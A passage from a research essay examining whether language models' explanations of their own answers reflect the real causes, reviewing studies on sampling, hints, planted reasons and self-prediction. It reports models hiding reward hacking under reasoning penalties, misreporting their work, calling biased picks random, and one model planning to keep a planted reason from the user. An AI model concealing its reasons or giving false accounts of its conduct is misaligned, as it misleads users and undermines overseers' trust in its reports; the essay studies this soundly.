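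The wording of the user's question can also lead the model to describe a sampled token as a deliberate choice. "Why did you say that?" presupposes that the model had a reason, and a natural reply gives one. If the user asked "How did the software select that word?", the model would be more likely to mention sampling, even though it had produced "water" in the same way.

Gemini 1.5 Pro's account of writing a poem about elephants, reported by Comșa and Shanahan, shows how far such explanations can depart from what happened. The request for a description of the creative process assumed that there was one. The account lists six steps: brainstorming, imagery, sound, theme, structure and revision. The last step describes reading the poem aloud and adjusting it until it "felt right".

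The brainstorming step is as revealing as the impossible reading aloud, because anyone who had read the poem could have described it. Gemini says it jotted down ideas and gives four examples: "gentle giants", "wrinkled hide", "trumpet" and "ancient wisdom". All four appear in the finished poem. A real writer's notes would probably also include something the writer dropped, but Gemini doesn't mention any rejected words or lines.

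Comșa and Shanahan also read the model's explanation charitably. "Thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" could correspond to activations that represent elephants' features. The remark about a simple rhyme scheme is more likely to be true, because the rhyme in the first two lines was in the context when the model wrote the rest, and raised the probability of further rhymes. A model that reasons before it answers could really make small adjustments to the wording, but this model didn't reason first. They still consider imitation by far the most plausible explanation.

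Gemini's account of the rhyme scheme correctly says that the first couplet influenced the later ones, but it describes that influence as a choice. The model need not have settled on couplets beforehand. A different token sampled early in the poem might have led to another pattern, which Gemini could have explained just as easily.

### What training can reward

*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues that none of the usual stages of training does much to make a model report its own states accurately.

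In the first stage, the network learns to predict text that mostly came from people, and knowledge of its own activations is little help with that. The essay gives the example of a Reddit thread about mental imagery that breaks off at "When I try to examine my visual perception, I". The "I" is the person posting, so a network that continued the message by describing its own states would predict the text badly. People also don't write by sampling tokens, so apart from texts about language models, the training data contains hardly any true statements of the kind "this word was unlikely, but a random draw selected it".

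In the next stage, developers train the model to give replies that people prefer. Someone rating the model's explanation of why it wrote "water" normally sees only the conversation. "I wanted something simple" looks the same to them whether "water" had a probability of 0.05 or 0.98, so their rating can't reward the model for telling these cases apart. In a further stage, the model practises on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematical proofs. The program checks the answer but not the model's later account of how it reached that answer.

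The essay acknowledges that knowing how certain it is could help a model answer truthfully. But this certainty is about whether an answer is correct, and "water" is a correct answer to "Name a drink" no matter how unlikely the model was to sample it.

Training might favour deliberate-sounding explanations even if raters could see the probabilities. In the 70 of 100 runs where the reply is "tea", the network did give that answer the highest probability, so "I picked the most obvious drink" is a reasonable description. A model that always explained its answer this way would be roughly right most of the time.

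Users don't ask about all answers equally often, though. Suppose they question 2% of the "tea" and "coffee" replies but 20% of the "water" replies, because "water" surprises them more. In 1,000 conversations, they would ask 14 questions about tea, 5 about coffee and 10 about water. More than half of the questions would concern a word other than the network's most probable one, although such words make up only 30% of the replies. The usual style of explanation would therefore fail more often for the replies users ask about than for replies in general.

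### A penalty that changed the account

Training can also change what a model says about its behaviour without improving the behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an example from a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run concerned reward hacking, in which a model uses a shortcut to score well without doing the task as intended. A penalty for such shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

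According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model didn't mention would then have risen from 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. So the penalty didn't stop the model from taking shortcuts. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. The pressure on the reasoning, rather than training in general, therefore probably caused the decline in the first run.

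The run involved text that the model wrote while working, not an explanation that a user asked for afterwards. A single small run also can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. But the same separation is possible in later explanations. If raters preferred confident reasons to explanations that mention chance, training could make confident reasons more common without changing how the sampler selects words.

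None of this requires the model to plan a deception. *why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, finds that models often misreport their work after reasoning no more suspicious than "Let me summarize what I've done." Across many models, those that cheated more on tasks also more often invented plausible answers to impossible questions, such as questions about software that doesn't exist. The study treats this as weak evidence of a general tendency to make things up, because developers' priorities could have caused both behaviors.

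### When the user asks for a random choice

Models don't seem to describe everything they do as deliberate. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein et al., 2026) found that when a user asks for a random choice, models describe the choice as random.

In one experiment, models rated 100 leisure activities in Los Angeles from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, they then had to pick between two of the activities "completely at random" to settle a debate among friends. Truly random picks would not correlate with the ratings. GPT-5.5 without tools picked activities it had rated highly far more often, with a correlation of 0.82. Most of the other models were also biased, though Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were not when they reasoned at the maximum setting. The models still mostly presented their picks as random.

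The researchers then gave the models sources of randomness. When GPT-5.5 had a tool that returned the exact time, it used the tool in every reply, but the correlation was still 0.53. It often checked the time before deciding which digits would stand for which activity. With a coin-flip tool, where heads naturally means the first option, the correlation fell to 0.14.

Claude Opus 4.7 did something similar at a lower reasoning setting. It had rated climbing Mount Baldy at 73 and bottle service at a nightclub at 20.5. In one run, it decided that an even number meant the first option, and this selected the mountain. In another, that rule would have selected the nightclub, but the model used a different rule and picked the mountain again. The model made up the rule to suit an outcome it already favoured, although the rule looks like the cause of the pick.

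In these conversations, the models' accounts mention chance but leave out the preference, while the account in the drink conversation does the reverse. The causes may be much the same in both cases, since without a tool the sampler draws from probabilities that already favor one option, but the requests call for different accounts. This is some of the best evidence that the accounts depend on the conversation and not on what caused the tokens.

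The comparison has limits. A bias is visible only over many picks, so Betley and colleagues can't tell whether any particular pick was biased. They also can't fully rule out that the models were choosing what they thought best for the user. In some runs, the summary of the model's reasoning showed it deliberately choosing its preferred activity, but the model then called the pick random in its reply. In those replies, the model made a false statement about something it had just written, which is worse than a confabulation.

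### Imitation, role play and consistency

Imitation of human reports is the simplest explanation of the elephant poem, because human poets read their poems aloud. It also fits Claude's account of addition, which described the method taught at school. But imitation alone doesn't determine which human account a model will copy, because people explain their words by their intentions and also talk about flipping coins.

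Role play can fill this gap. On this view, the model continues the role the conversation gives it, so it speaks as an author when someone asks about a poem and as an impartial outsider when friends want a random pick. Chat training also gives the model a default role as a helpful assistant who writes coherently and can explain what it writes. An assistant that kept to this role would know that it can't read aloud, so Gemini's slip suggests that the habits of human authors can override the role. Newer models may avoid such obvious mistakes but still describe a sampled word as one the assistant meant to say.

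Pressure for consistency could explain why the model defends "water" instead of saying that tea would have been a better answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer if it could see the answer and took it to be its own. When the prompt attributed the answer to a different model of similar size, the bias largely disappeared. The word "you" in "Why did you say that?" may therefore add to the pressure, because it attributes the answer to the model.

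The experiment measured whether the model kept its answer, so it is only indirect evidence about how models explain their answers. Consistency also can't account for the elephant poem, where nobody had challenged an earlier statement. And it isn't clearly an alternative to imitation, since people defend their own choices and a model could have learned this from their writing.

These accounts overlap, and existing experiments don't measure how much each contributes. In every account, the explanation depends on the word already in the text and on what kind of answer fits the conversation. The model could produce it without using the states that preceded "water".

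### A stated reason can be partly true

It would be wrong to conclude that such reasons are always false. Suppose the network did associate water with simplicity, and that this raised water's score by 1. Without the association, the weight of "water" would have been smaller by a factor of e, about 2.7:

probability(water) = (0.05 ÷ 2.7) ÷ (0.70 + 0.25 + 0.05 ÷ 2.7) ≈ 0.019

In 1,000 runs, water would then appear about 19 times instead of 50. With the same random draws, about 31 of the 50 "water" replies (62%) would have named a different drink. So for any one of these replies, it is more likely than not that the word would not have appeared without the association. "Partly because it's simple" would be a true and informative answer.

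It still wouldn't explain why the reply was "water" and not "tea", because the association was just as active in the 950 runs that produced tea or coffee.

The sentence "I chose water because it's simple" combines several claims:

- Water is simple. This is true, and anyone can check it.
- Its simplicity made the word more likely. This may be true, and an experimenter with access to the network could find out.
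- The model compared the possible drinks and preferred water. This is false, because the network favoured tea.

A reader who knows the first claim is true and finds the second plausible will easily accept the third. If the reply had been "tea", the third claim would have been much closer to the truth, since tea did come out ahead. The explanation would have the same wording either way.

Shkolnikov refers to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who distinguished a reason that merely makes sense of an action from the reason for which someone acted, which must be one of the action's causes. Simplicity could pass this test as a cause of the word's probability. But if the network never used the association, simplicity only makes sense of the word afterwards. The sentence alone isn't enough to tell which is the case.

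Sampling sometimes selects an answer that contradicts the context and that the model considered less likely than the correct one. Shkolnikov showed models a log of equipment events and asked questions such as whether more than five entries recorded a warning (seven did). The models usually gave the correct "Yes" a higher probability, but the sampler could still select "No". When the sampling settings allowed the false answer, about one in five sampled answers was false. If a model then cited the log to explain a "No" that it had rated less likely, the explanation would be wrong, because the log supported "Yes" and so did the model's probabilities.

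### When a model calls the word an accident

If the user pointed out the error in the log, the model would probably generate an apology for miscounting. That explanation might be wrong too, since the network could have given the right answer the highest probability before sampling picked another token. The apology still attributes the error to an author who tried to answer and made a mistake.

The experiments with forced words showed that some models call a word an accident when it clearly doesn't fit, like "bread" after an unrelated sentence. When an injected concept makes the word seem to fit, they more often accept it and invent a reason for it.

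Human writing also has a standard way to explain this, the slip of the tongue, in which someone means one word and says another. That explanation fits "bread" because the mismatch is obvious. The model didn't mean to say "water" rather than "tea" either, but "water" makes sense as an answer, so no one would notice a slip. Little in the text prompts the model to apologize, and it can easily offer reasons for the answer.

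## Testing explanations by changing the causes of the answer

When a model says it chose "water" because water is simple, an experimenter can change a suspected cause of the answer and check whether the explanation changes with it. This test applies Lindsey's grounding criterion. The experimenter can learn more from it than from rereading the explanation, which won't show whether the stated reason is true.

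### One cause at a time

Suppose the system prompt in the drink conversation includes the line "You are a fitness coach", and the experimenter wants to know whether the model can report the line's influence. The test has four steps:

1. Run the conversation with the line and without it, and keep everything else the same.
2. Compare the answers. If the line makes no difference to them, it wasn't a cause, and an explanation that cites it is wrong.
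3. Ask for an explanation in both versions.
4. Check whether the explanation cites the line when it made a difference and leaves it out when it didn't.

An explanation can fail by leaving out a cause or by citing something that had no influence. Most experiments test only for omissions. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) found both kinds of failure in the reasons models gave for their decisions. Some of the difference between the stated reasons and the actual causes may arise because a model can mention a changed number more easily than a change in a paragraph's wording.

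The random draw makes the second step harder. Suppose the line about the coach raises the probability of "water" from 0.05 to 0.20. If we compare one reply with the line to one without it, usually neither will be "water", so we won't see the effect. In 100 runs with the line, about 20 replies would be "water", and about 5 of those would have appeared without it. So even a perfect explanation should attribute only about three quarters of the "water" replies to the line.

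An experimenter can get around this in several ways. In Simmons' causal model, the prompt and the random numbers are separate inputs, so an experimenter who controls the sampler can change the prompt and reuse the same draws. Greedy decoding removes the random draw. A third way is to compare probabilities instead of replies. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) hold a whole response fixed and measure how adding a suggestion to the prompt changes the next-token distribution throughout the response. They used this to trace suggestions that two small reasoning models followed without acknowledging them. A substantial part of the influence passed through the activations at the question and at filler tokens, and it could change how a model framed its justification or even which answer it gave.

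Another difficulty is that a different answer needs a different explanation. If the line about the coach changes the answer from "tea" to "water", the model will stop praising tea and start praising water, whether or not the explanation has anything to do with the line. To separate the line's effect on the explanation from the answer's effect, the experimenter can force the same answer in both versions and change only the line.

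*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) did this with a planted statement in which an authority endorses a particular wrong option. After establishing that the statement influenced the decision, the experimenters fixed the answer at that option and changed which option the authority endorsed. They used three methods to look for the statement's influence on the explanation, and no effect survived the controls. The paper lists two weaknesses of this design: explaining a forced answer differs from explaining a chosen one, and changing the endorsement also changes whether the authority agrees with the answer. The negative result also doesn't prove that the explanation had no access to the statement, because the network could have represented it in a way that the three methods miss.

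Experimenters can also change activations directly, as in the experiments with injected concepts, but causes in the text are the easiest to change.

### Hints that models use without mentioning

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the current tests to Turpin and colleagues, who added misleading cues to prompts in 2023. Some cues attributed an answer to an expert, and others were patterns in the correct answers to earlier examples. The models' answers shifted towards those the cues suggested, but their step-by-step reasoning didn't mention the cues.

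In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the test to models trained to reason before they answer. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where the hint had changed the answer. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions. Chen and colleagues also trained models in a way that made them rely more on hints, and the reasoning mentioned this reliance less than 2% of the time.

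These figures all describe reasoning that comes before the answer and can itself be a cause of it. Nobody has asked the model to list its influences in that reasoning. A model that never mentions a hint there might still name it if a user asked afterwards, since the hint is still in the context.

Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, or 29% of those with a hint. In these cases, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Hints that appealed to consistency were acknowledged least often (35.5%), followed by sycophancy hints (53.9%).

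Small differences between these rates mean little, because the rates depend on what one counts as acknowledgement. In separate work on the same 10,276 cases, Young found that three classification methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For sycophancy hints, agreement between methods could be barely better than chance.

Young also compared the reasoning with the answer text that follows it. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. The models may instead have left the hint out because answer text normally argues for the selected option. A keyword search also can't easily distinguish a model that credits the hint with influencing its answer from one that merely notices the hint.

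How often a model acknowledges a hint can depend heavily on the type of hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Both kinds were plain text in its context, so the model could read them equally well. A low rate of acknowledgement is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot access a cause.

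Hint tests may also be becoming less useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that the newest models follow such hints less often, which leaves fewer changed answers to study. Researchers can instead look for biases that nobody planted. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, compared models' answers to different versions of the same question. The answers showed biases linked to how the question was phrased, and the models sometimes changed the facts between versions in ways that supported the biased answer. Differences in which facts a model recalls could produce a similar pattern, but wouldn't easily explain why the changes so consistently supported the bias.

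A change in conditions can also reverse a model's answer while barely changing the reasoning that is supposed to lead to it. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) collected questions that a model answered in opposite ways under two conditions. The reasoning for the two opposite answers was 96% as similar as the reasoning in pairs that led to the same answer. In one example, both pieces of reasoning listed the same three facts about an astronomer, a comet and a guitar teacher, and differed only in what the model finally credited for its answer.

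### Causes inside the reasoning

The written reasoning is also text, so an experimenter can remove parts of it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B on 15 simple maths problems, then had the model regenerate a later sentence. They used greedy decoding so that sampling couldn't account for any change.

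In one problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Deleting the sentence that restated these numbers did not change the later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters", presumably because the numbers were still in the question. Deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did change it, so a sentence with no information about sprints was a cause of the later one, although hardly anyone would give it as a reason.

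Levy and colleagues then asked 80 people to pick which of four sentences mattered, and showed them how the later sentence would change. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where at least half the participants agreed, the most popular choice was usually wrong. People who judge a model's explanation by whether it sounds right rely on the same kind of intuition.

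Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, added reasons to a model's reasoning instead of removing them. They used 50 requests such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century", where a model almost always includes one particular item, here Einstein. They inserted a reason for leaving that item out, either an extreme one, such as hatred of humans, or a plausible one, such as pseudoscientists' misuse of Einstein's name. The model continued its reasoning and gave its list, and they then asked it why the item was missing.

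| Model | Item on the list: no planted reason | Extreme reason | Plausible reason | Planted reason disclosed: extreme | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The planted reasons clearly influenced the lists. When the models didn't disclose these reasons, they usually invented others, such as a wish to cover more fields of science.

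Both kinds of reason led Qwen3-235B to leave the item off its lists about equally often, but it disclosed the plausible reasons four times as often as the extreme ones. The planted text was in the same position in both cases, so a difference in access can't easily explain the gap. The model seems to have disclosed reasons that suit a helpful assistant and left out those that don't.

In one published transcript, DeepSeek-R1 recalls the planted hatred in its new reasoning, adds that "the user must never know", and plans a respectable explanation about dates. The model had read the cause and stated it in its reasoning, so its reply was a false statement rather than a confabulation. However, the system prompt had told the model that the user couldn't see its reasoning without permission, which may have encouraged the secrecy. When Hao and colleagues put a similar hateful instruction in the user's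 message instead, DeepSeek-R1 said that it had left out the item because the user asked it to.

The disclosure rates may also be too low. Hao and colleagues counted a reply as disclosure only if it restated the planted reason and presented it as the model's own. They also say in one place that they asked the follow-up question when the item was missing, and in another that they asked it in all 30,000 runs with a planted reason. If they asked it every time, some models had to explain the absence of an item that was on the list. DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate for plausible reasons could then be as high as 63%, rather than 35.3%, among the lists that left the item out.

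### Preferences planted by training

Causes in the weights are harder to test because researchers can't delete something a model has learned the way they can delete a line of text. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) addressed this by training models to have preferences whose exact strengths the researchers knew.

They invented 100 situations in which a character makes one type of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For every character, they drew five random weights between −100 and +100. The training examples then showed the character choosing whichever option had the higher score:

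score(option) = Σ weight(i) × value(i), over the five attributes

Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 choices each, 50 per character, without ever mentioning the weights. They then had the models make new choices, used these to estimate the models' weights, and asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighed each attribute. The models couldn't guess the weights from common sense because the weights were random, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They also couldn't infer the weights from the text, because the conversations in which they reported the weights didn't include their choices.

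| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and weights used in choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights used and weights reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights used and weights reported, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights used and weights reported by the original model, without the planted preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |

GPT-4o's reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights it used at a correlation of 0.54, and about 55% at 0.74. The highest correlation that researchers have found in people is about 0.80. Training on accurate reports also raised the correlation for preferences that nobody had planted, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model.

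This is probably the clearest evidence that a model can report a cause that appears nowhere in its context. The planted weights changed both the choices and the reports, while the original models' reports were almost unrelated to them. But the model could produce these reports without inspecting its choices. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the training that taught a model to choose low ceilings may also have taught it to describe Macbeth as someone who likes low ceilings. The choices and reports would then agree even though neither was based on the other.

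The reports are also about a general tendency, such as favouring tea, and not about why the model gave one particular answer.

### An outsider with the same transcript

Anyone who sees the line about the fitness coach might guess that it made "water" more likely. A test of privileged access therefore needs an outsider, usually another model, that reads the same transcript and explains the same answer.

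*Introspective Interpretability* (Li, 2024) sets a demanding standard for this comparison. The outsider gets the same amount of training and computation as the first model, and has access to that model's inputs and outputs, so it could run the model on other prompts and observe the results. A model that explains itself only by simulating its own answer and describing the result would have no advantage over such an outsider.

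In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about their own behaviour, such as what the second character of their output would be in response to a given prompt. In one comparison, a model predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while a second model trained on the same facts about the first was correct 31.8% of the time.

The advantage disappeared when a model had to predict whether it would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" It was right 74.5% of the time, and the other model was right 76.5% of the time. Self-prediction also failed for longer responses. Researchers and critics have suggested that the models simulate a short answer internally and report a property of it, which would be hard to do with a long one. In that case, the models could predict their answers without necessarily having access to the causes.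 For questions about hints and influences, the failure to predict a change of answer is perhaps more relevant than the success with single characters.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raised a more basic objection. A model may predict itself better than another model does merely because the two differ in training data and behavior. A fair test has to compare the model with an outsider that is nearly identical to it.

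They tested 21 open models on grammar and on predicting the next word, without any special training. In the word task, they first measured which of two words a model considered the better continuation:

preference = log P(word 1 | text) − log P(word 2 | text)

They then asked the model in a prompt which continuation was better and measured its preference for answering "1" or "2". If models could access their own probabilities, a model's stated preferences should match its own measured preferences more closely than those of a nearly identical model. The set of models included versions of the same OLMo model that started training from different random numbers, which are about as similar as two models can be.

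Agreement between two models rose with their similarity, and being the same model added nothing further. Song, Mahowald and Hu conclude that neither task shows any sign of privileged access. The models hadn't been trained to predict themselves, so the result doesn't rule out an ability that training can produce, as in the experiments by Binder and colleagues. But because agreement varies with similarity, later comparisons should be treated with caution if the outside model comes from a different family.

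Mayne and colleagues made the most recent comparison, and it has exactly this problem. They judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict the model's other answers. A model might assess a patient for heart disease and explain its diagnosis. Another model, the predictor, then has to guess what the first model would say about a patient who differs in one or two respects, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

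gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. They then replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer.

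| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from outsiders' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, the models' own explanations helped more than explanations from other models, but those from other models still provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Most of the value of a self-explanation therefore seems to come from giving sensible reasons for the answer, which another competent model can also do.

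The remaining advantage is consistent, but privileged access is only one possible source. Some models could read their own earlier reasoning, although this can't explain the advantage in Gemma 3, which doesn't reason before it answers. The advantage may also come from a model's similarity to itself, because the outsiders all came from other model families. A model that tends to give a lot of weight to age when it judges heart disease may also tend to mention age when it explains a judgement, without reading anything from the computation behind that judgement. An outsider with the same tendency might do just as well. Mayne and colleagues also varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer, so their figures don't separate explanations that could have influenced the answer from those written after it.

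Even when explanations help on average, some are misleading. About 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to guess wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. The principle couldn't have been the whole reason, because following it would have meant continuing straight both times.

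Random sampling also limits this kind of test, because no explanation can make a model's answers fully predictable if its answers to the same question vary between runs. Mayne and colleagues repeated the questions many times for two models and calculated the gain for a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer. This gain would have been 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were about 35%, so chance accounted for only a minority of the failures.

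### Swapping two words that were nearly tied

None of these tests covers the random draw used in sampling. The number drawn left no trace, so no explanation can reflect its value, but an explanation can still include the fact that the answer could easily have been different. The best test of this is a case where two answers were almost equally likely.

Suppose the network gives "tea" a probability of 0.48 and "coffee" 0.45, with the remaining 0.07 spread over other drinks. The experimenter forces "tea" as the reply in half of the runs and "coffee" in the other half, and asks, "Why did you say that?" The network's state just before the word is the same in both halves. The experimenter then counts three kinds of explanation:

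- It mentions chance or sampling.
- It says that another drink would have been about as good or as likely.
- It gives only reasons for the drink in the reply.

When the forced word is "tea", the model might output that it chose tea because it is comforting, and when the forced word is "coffee", that it chose coffee because it is energising. Since only the forced word differed, that word must have determined which reasons the model generated.

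Using tea and coffee, which are nearly tied, avoids two problems that would arise with tea and water. First, an improbable word like water may conflict with the model's earlier prediction, and the model could respond to that mismatch. Second, a forced answer may differ from a chosen one. With tea and coffee, 93 of 100 sampled replies would have been one of the two words anyway, and forcing a word leaves the same activations as sampling it. The hidden temperature hardly matters either. At a temperature of 0.5, tea is 1.14 times as likely as coffee instead of 1.07 times, and only greedy decoding would produce tea every time.

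The experimenter also needs to count mentions after questions with a clear favourite, such as tea at 0.90 and coffee at 0.03, because a model might mention sampling in every explanation just because its training data discussed it. If a model mentioned an equally good alternative in 40% of explanations after near-ties and 10% after clear favourites, that would suggest that the explanations depend on how close the alternatives were. Equal rates would suggest that the model was repeating a stock phrase.

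Even a clear difference wouldn't prove privileged access, because people also know that tea and coffee are both common answers. Another model, preferably a close relative, should explain the same transcripts, and the set should include near-ties that nobody would guess from the text. The request also needs careful wording. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) reports that Phi-4 sometimes added notes about randomness when asked only to output a random number. One note described the number as "randomly generated", and another said that the model couldn't actually generate random numbers. These remarks follow from the request and reveal little about how the software selected the number.

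No published study appears to have run this test. Shkolnikov's experiment with secret choices comes close, but its answer format ruled out any mention of chance.

Another similar test comes from research on choice blindness, in which people defend a choice they didn't make. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI responses, then sometimes showed them the rejected response as if they had chosen it. The participants noticed only 9% of 200 such swaps and often praised details of the response they had rejected.

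Wu then calmly told 15 models that they had preferred the other response. Nine almost never accepted this, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. Models were more likely to accept it when their original preference was weak, the condition most like a near-tie. But their original choice was still in the context, so they could detect the false claim by rereading. When the first reply contained a label without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. In the near-tie test, rereading wouldn't help, because the transcript would contain only the forced word.

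*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) produced, as a by-product, roughly 10,000 explanations of actions that the model had just argued against. In its simulations, the software drew each agent's action separately from the text in which the agent argued for an action, so the two could disagree, especially when the probability of an action was near 0.5. Of the 92,874 decisions where other agents could see the explanations, 27% involved a disagreement, and for 11% the software had the model write a new explanation to fit the drawn action. Counting how many of these new explanations mention chance or the other option's merits would be an easy first step towards the near-tie test. It wouldn't replace the test, because the model received the action and had to justify it rather than answer an open question.

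### What each test can establish

The designs measure different things, so a model that does well on one may still fail another:

| What the experimenter changes | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A hint in the prompt | The model can report a cause that is in its context | Whether it used anything except the text |
| A reason in the model's earlier reasoning | The model will disclose that reason when asked | Whether it could explain an answer it gave without written reasoning |
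| Preferences, through training | Reports can follow a learned tendency that appears nowhere in the text | Whether the model reads the tendency during a choice, and what caused any single answer |
| Who explains the answer | The model's own explanations contain something that the outsider's lack | Whether this comes from access or from similarity, unless the outsider is a near-twin |
| Which of two nearly tied words appears | Explanations reflect how close the alternatives were | Anything about the draw itself |

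Poor results are harder to interpret than good ones. A model that leaves out a hint may have been unable to connect it with the answer, or may have made the connection and given a more acceptable explanation instead. Hao and colleagues could distinguish these possibilities in a few cases, but only because they could read the model's reasoning about what to tell the user.

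## What logs, resampling and training can add

A company that runs a model can record information the network never has access to, such as the random number used to choose each word. If nobody recorded it, an experimenter can still learn something about the causes of a word by running the model again. Developers can also change what the network receives after each word, or train it to describe its own activations. These methods recover information about different parts of what caused "water".

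### What a log makes it possible to say

Each row of the table adds one item to the log.

| The log contains | What one can then say about "water" |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The network gave tea 0.70 and water only 0.05 |
| The temperature as well | At a temperature of 1, water's actual chance was also 0.05 |
| The random number as well | The draw was 0.97, and any draw below 0.95 would have given tea or coffee |

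The probabilities provide the result of the computation, but not the reasons for it, and the random number provides the draw. The temperature matters because a log may record the probabilities before temperature is applied. If the temperature had been 2, the actual chance of sampling "water" would have been 0.14.

If the software also adds the log to the context, the model can truthfully answer that water had a 5% chance. This doesn't show privileged access, since any other model could give the same answer from the same log, but that hardly matters to the user.

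A logged draw can also help show whether the sampler selected a word or someone inserted it, which activations can't do. If a developer had replaced the sampled word with "water", rerunning the sampler with the logged draw would give "tea" or "coffee" 95% of the time and expose the replacement. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) use this idea to check whether companies run the models they advertise. They point out that a record of activations isn't enough, because a dishonest company could write any text and compute the matching activations.

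Faults in the sampler are another cause that only a log would reveal. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that prevented the most likely tokens from being sampled for weeks, which put Thai or Chinese characters in some replies to English prompts. If such a bug had removed "tea", the network's probabilities would still have looked normal. But with the same draws, correct software would have produced a different drink in 70% of the cases where the reply was "water".

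### Why a seed may not reproduce the reply

A seed reproduces a reply only if everything else stays the same. If the developer has updated the system prompt, or an agent looks up a web page that has changed, the token probabilities change and the same random numbers can produce a different reply. Hydari and Iqbal therefore recommend saving the whole constructed context and any tool results.

The serving conditions can affect the output even when the text is identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the batch size, the number of graphics processors and their version can all change a model's responses, especially in reasoning models, where a small early difference can grow. Rounding might move the boundary between "coffee" and "water" slightly from 0.95, so a draw of 0.9501 might give "coffee", while a draw of 0.97 would probably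 still give "water".

When Karvonen and colleagues reran models with a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens matched. They checked each token against the original text, so one mismatch couldn't affect the next, as it would in an ordinary rerun. If each token had an independent 98% chance of matching, about 36% of 50-token replies and 2% of 200-token replies would be identical.

A seed also fails when an experimenter restarts a reply from the middle. The random number generator would start its sequence over, so the first new token would get the number originally used for the first token of the reply. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* solves this by storing the generator's state before every token, which takes about 16 integers per token in PyTorch.

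### Running the same context again

Without a log, an experimenter can send the same context many times and count the replies. In 100 runs, about five will be "water", but a count of two or eight wouldn't be surprising. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many. This measures how much the reply depended on random sampling, but it can't recover the draw that produced the original reply.

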